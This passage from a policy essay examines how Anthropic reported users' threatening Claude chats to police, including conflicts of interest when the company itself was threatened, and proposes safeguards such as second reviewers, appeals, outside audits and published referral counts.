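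Anthropic's handling of the case is harder to defend. It waited more than three days after the message to call the police, though the public doesn't know when its staff first read it. According to Boguslaw, who investigated the company's security work for The American Prospect, Anthropic also refused to show police the messages, citing an internal policy. The police had to rely on Anthropic's summary, which Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports was that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". The words quoted in the press mention only Amodei. If the man wrote nothing worse, the summary exaggerated the threat, and the police could not have known.

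In most referrals, the provider has little personal stake in whether the user is dangerous. Here the target of the threat searched the conversation, judged it, described it to police and held the only full copy. The US Stored Communications Act has an exception for this situation, which lets a provider disclose communications to protect its own rights or property. Cheon and colleagues left that exception out when they derived their criteria because it protects the provider rather than people in danger.

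A second case followed on 24 November, when the South Korean man, annoyed by Claude's answers, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. According to Moon, Anthropic immediately told the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. Eight days later, officers searched his flat near Seoul while a tactical unit stood by. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), a version of an AFP report, calls the search a raid. Police found no explosives and closed the inquiry at the scene, though they were still considering whether he could be charged. He said he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke.

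This referral is weaker than the one in San Francisco. The man lived about 9,000 kilometres from the building, and press accounts mention no weapon, travel plan or date. On those facts, he had a target and a motive but no access. His chat may have contained more, but Anthropic probably would not have reported a similar threat against a distant shoe company.

Two of the three Anthropic referrals that the press has covered in detail involve threats against Anthropic. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because people angry at a chatbot naturally threaten its maker, and such threats make news. An auditor could test for favouritism by giving reviewers matched cases in which only the target changes, from Anthropic's chief executive to the head of a supermarket chain. The auditor could also compare how quickly real cases of each kind reached the police.

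The company's other security work makes the question more pressing. According to Boguslaw, Anthropic advertised for an analyst to track global threats "including geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism", and it keeps a list of "persons of interest" whose behaviour it follows over time. Boguslaw calls this monitoring of dissent. His main example is milder: staff learned that a protest had moved to an earlier time and took an executive in by a service entrance. Nothing he reports shows that Anthropic searches Claude conversations for activists. But if the people who keep that list can also read flagged chats, a user's politics could affect whether an outburst looks like a threat. The security team should be separate from the team that reviews flagged chats, and should see a chat only after reviewers have found a danger to someone's safety.

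Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic because it could face heavy liability if it kept quiet and someone died. According to Common Dreams, he expected AI companies to report too many people as public hatred of the companies grew. A provider should therefore have someone outside the company, such as a retained threat assessor, decide whether to report threats against it. If there is no time for that, the provider should call the police as any other victim would and send them the exact words of the threat.

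### Safeguards and their weaknesses

| Safeguard | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logged reasons | Lets an auditor compare similar cases that ended differently | A reviewer can decide first and find reasons afterwards |
| Second reviewer | Catches one person's mistake or grudge | Two people with the same training share the same blind spots |
| Identity check before referral | Protects people whose accounts others have used | Takes time, and can't prove who was typing |
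| Appeals | Can reverse a ban and correct the file | Nobody can appeal against a referral they don't know about |
| Outside auditors with access to cases | Can find errors that the provider would prefer to hide | The provider usually chooses and pays them, and more strangers read private chats |
| Published counts by country and outcome | Can reveal a sudden rise in one country | Don't show whether any single referral was right |

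Logs are most useful if reviewers record the facts for and against escalation before they choose a response. An auditor can then search for reasons that should carry little weight, such as "aggressive tone", and check whether they appear more often for users of some dialects. Staff who know that plaintiffs may read the log will be tempted to write as little as possible, so the form should require an entry for each fact.

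The second reviewer should work without seeing the first one's conclusion and, where possible, should know something the first did not, such as the user's language or how obsessive-compulsive disorder looks in a chat. This makes the second reviewer less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

Appeals can give a false picture of who is wrongly flagged. People with time, confidence and good English appeal more often, so a group may have few successful appeals because the system treats it well or because its members have given up on appealing. Auditors should draw a random sample of all bans, including those nobody contested. They also need the right to publish their findings and a contract that the provider can't end over unfavorable ones.

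OpenAI's transparency page for the first half of 2026 gives totals of 146 government requests for the content of users' chats and 620 for other data, but no total for threats the company reported on its own initiative. Even a simple table of referrals by country would help to expose political pressure. If referrals in one country rose from five to 60 in the months before an election, journalists there would know to ask why. For countries with only one or two cases, the provider may have to publish a range or combine several years, because an exact count could identify the user. Outcomes will be missing for countries where police refuse to report back, which may be where reported users are in the most danger.
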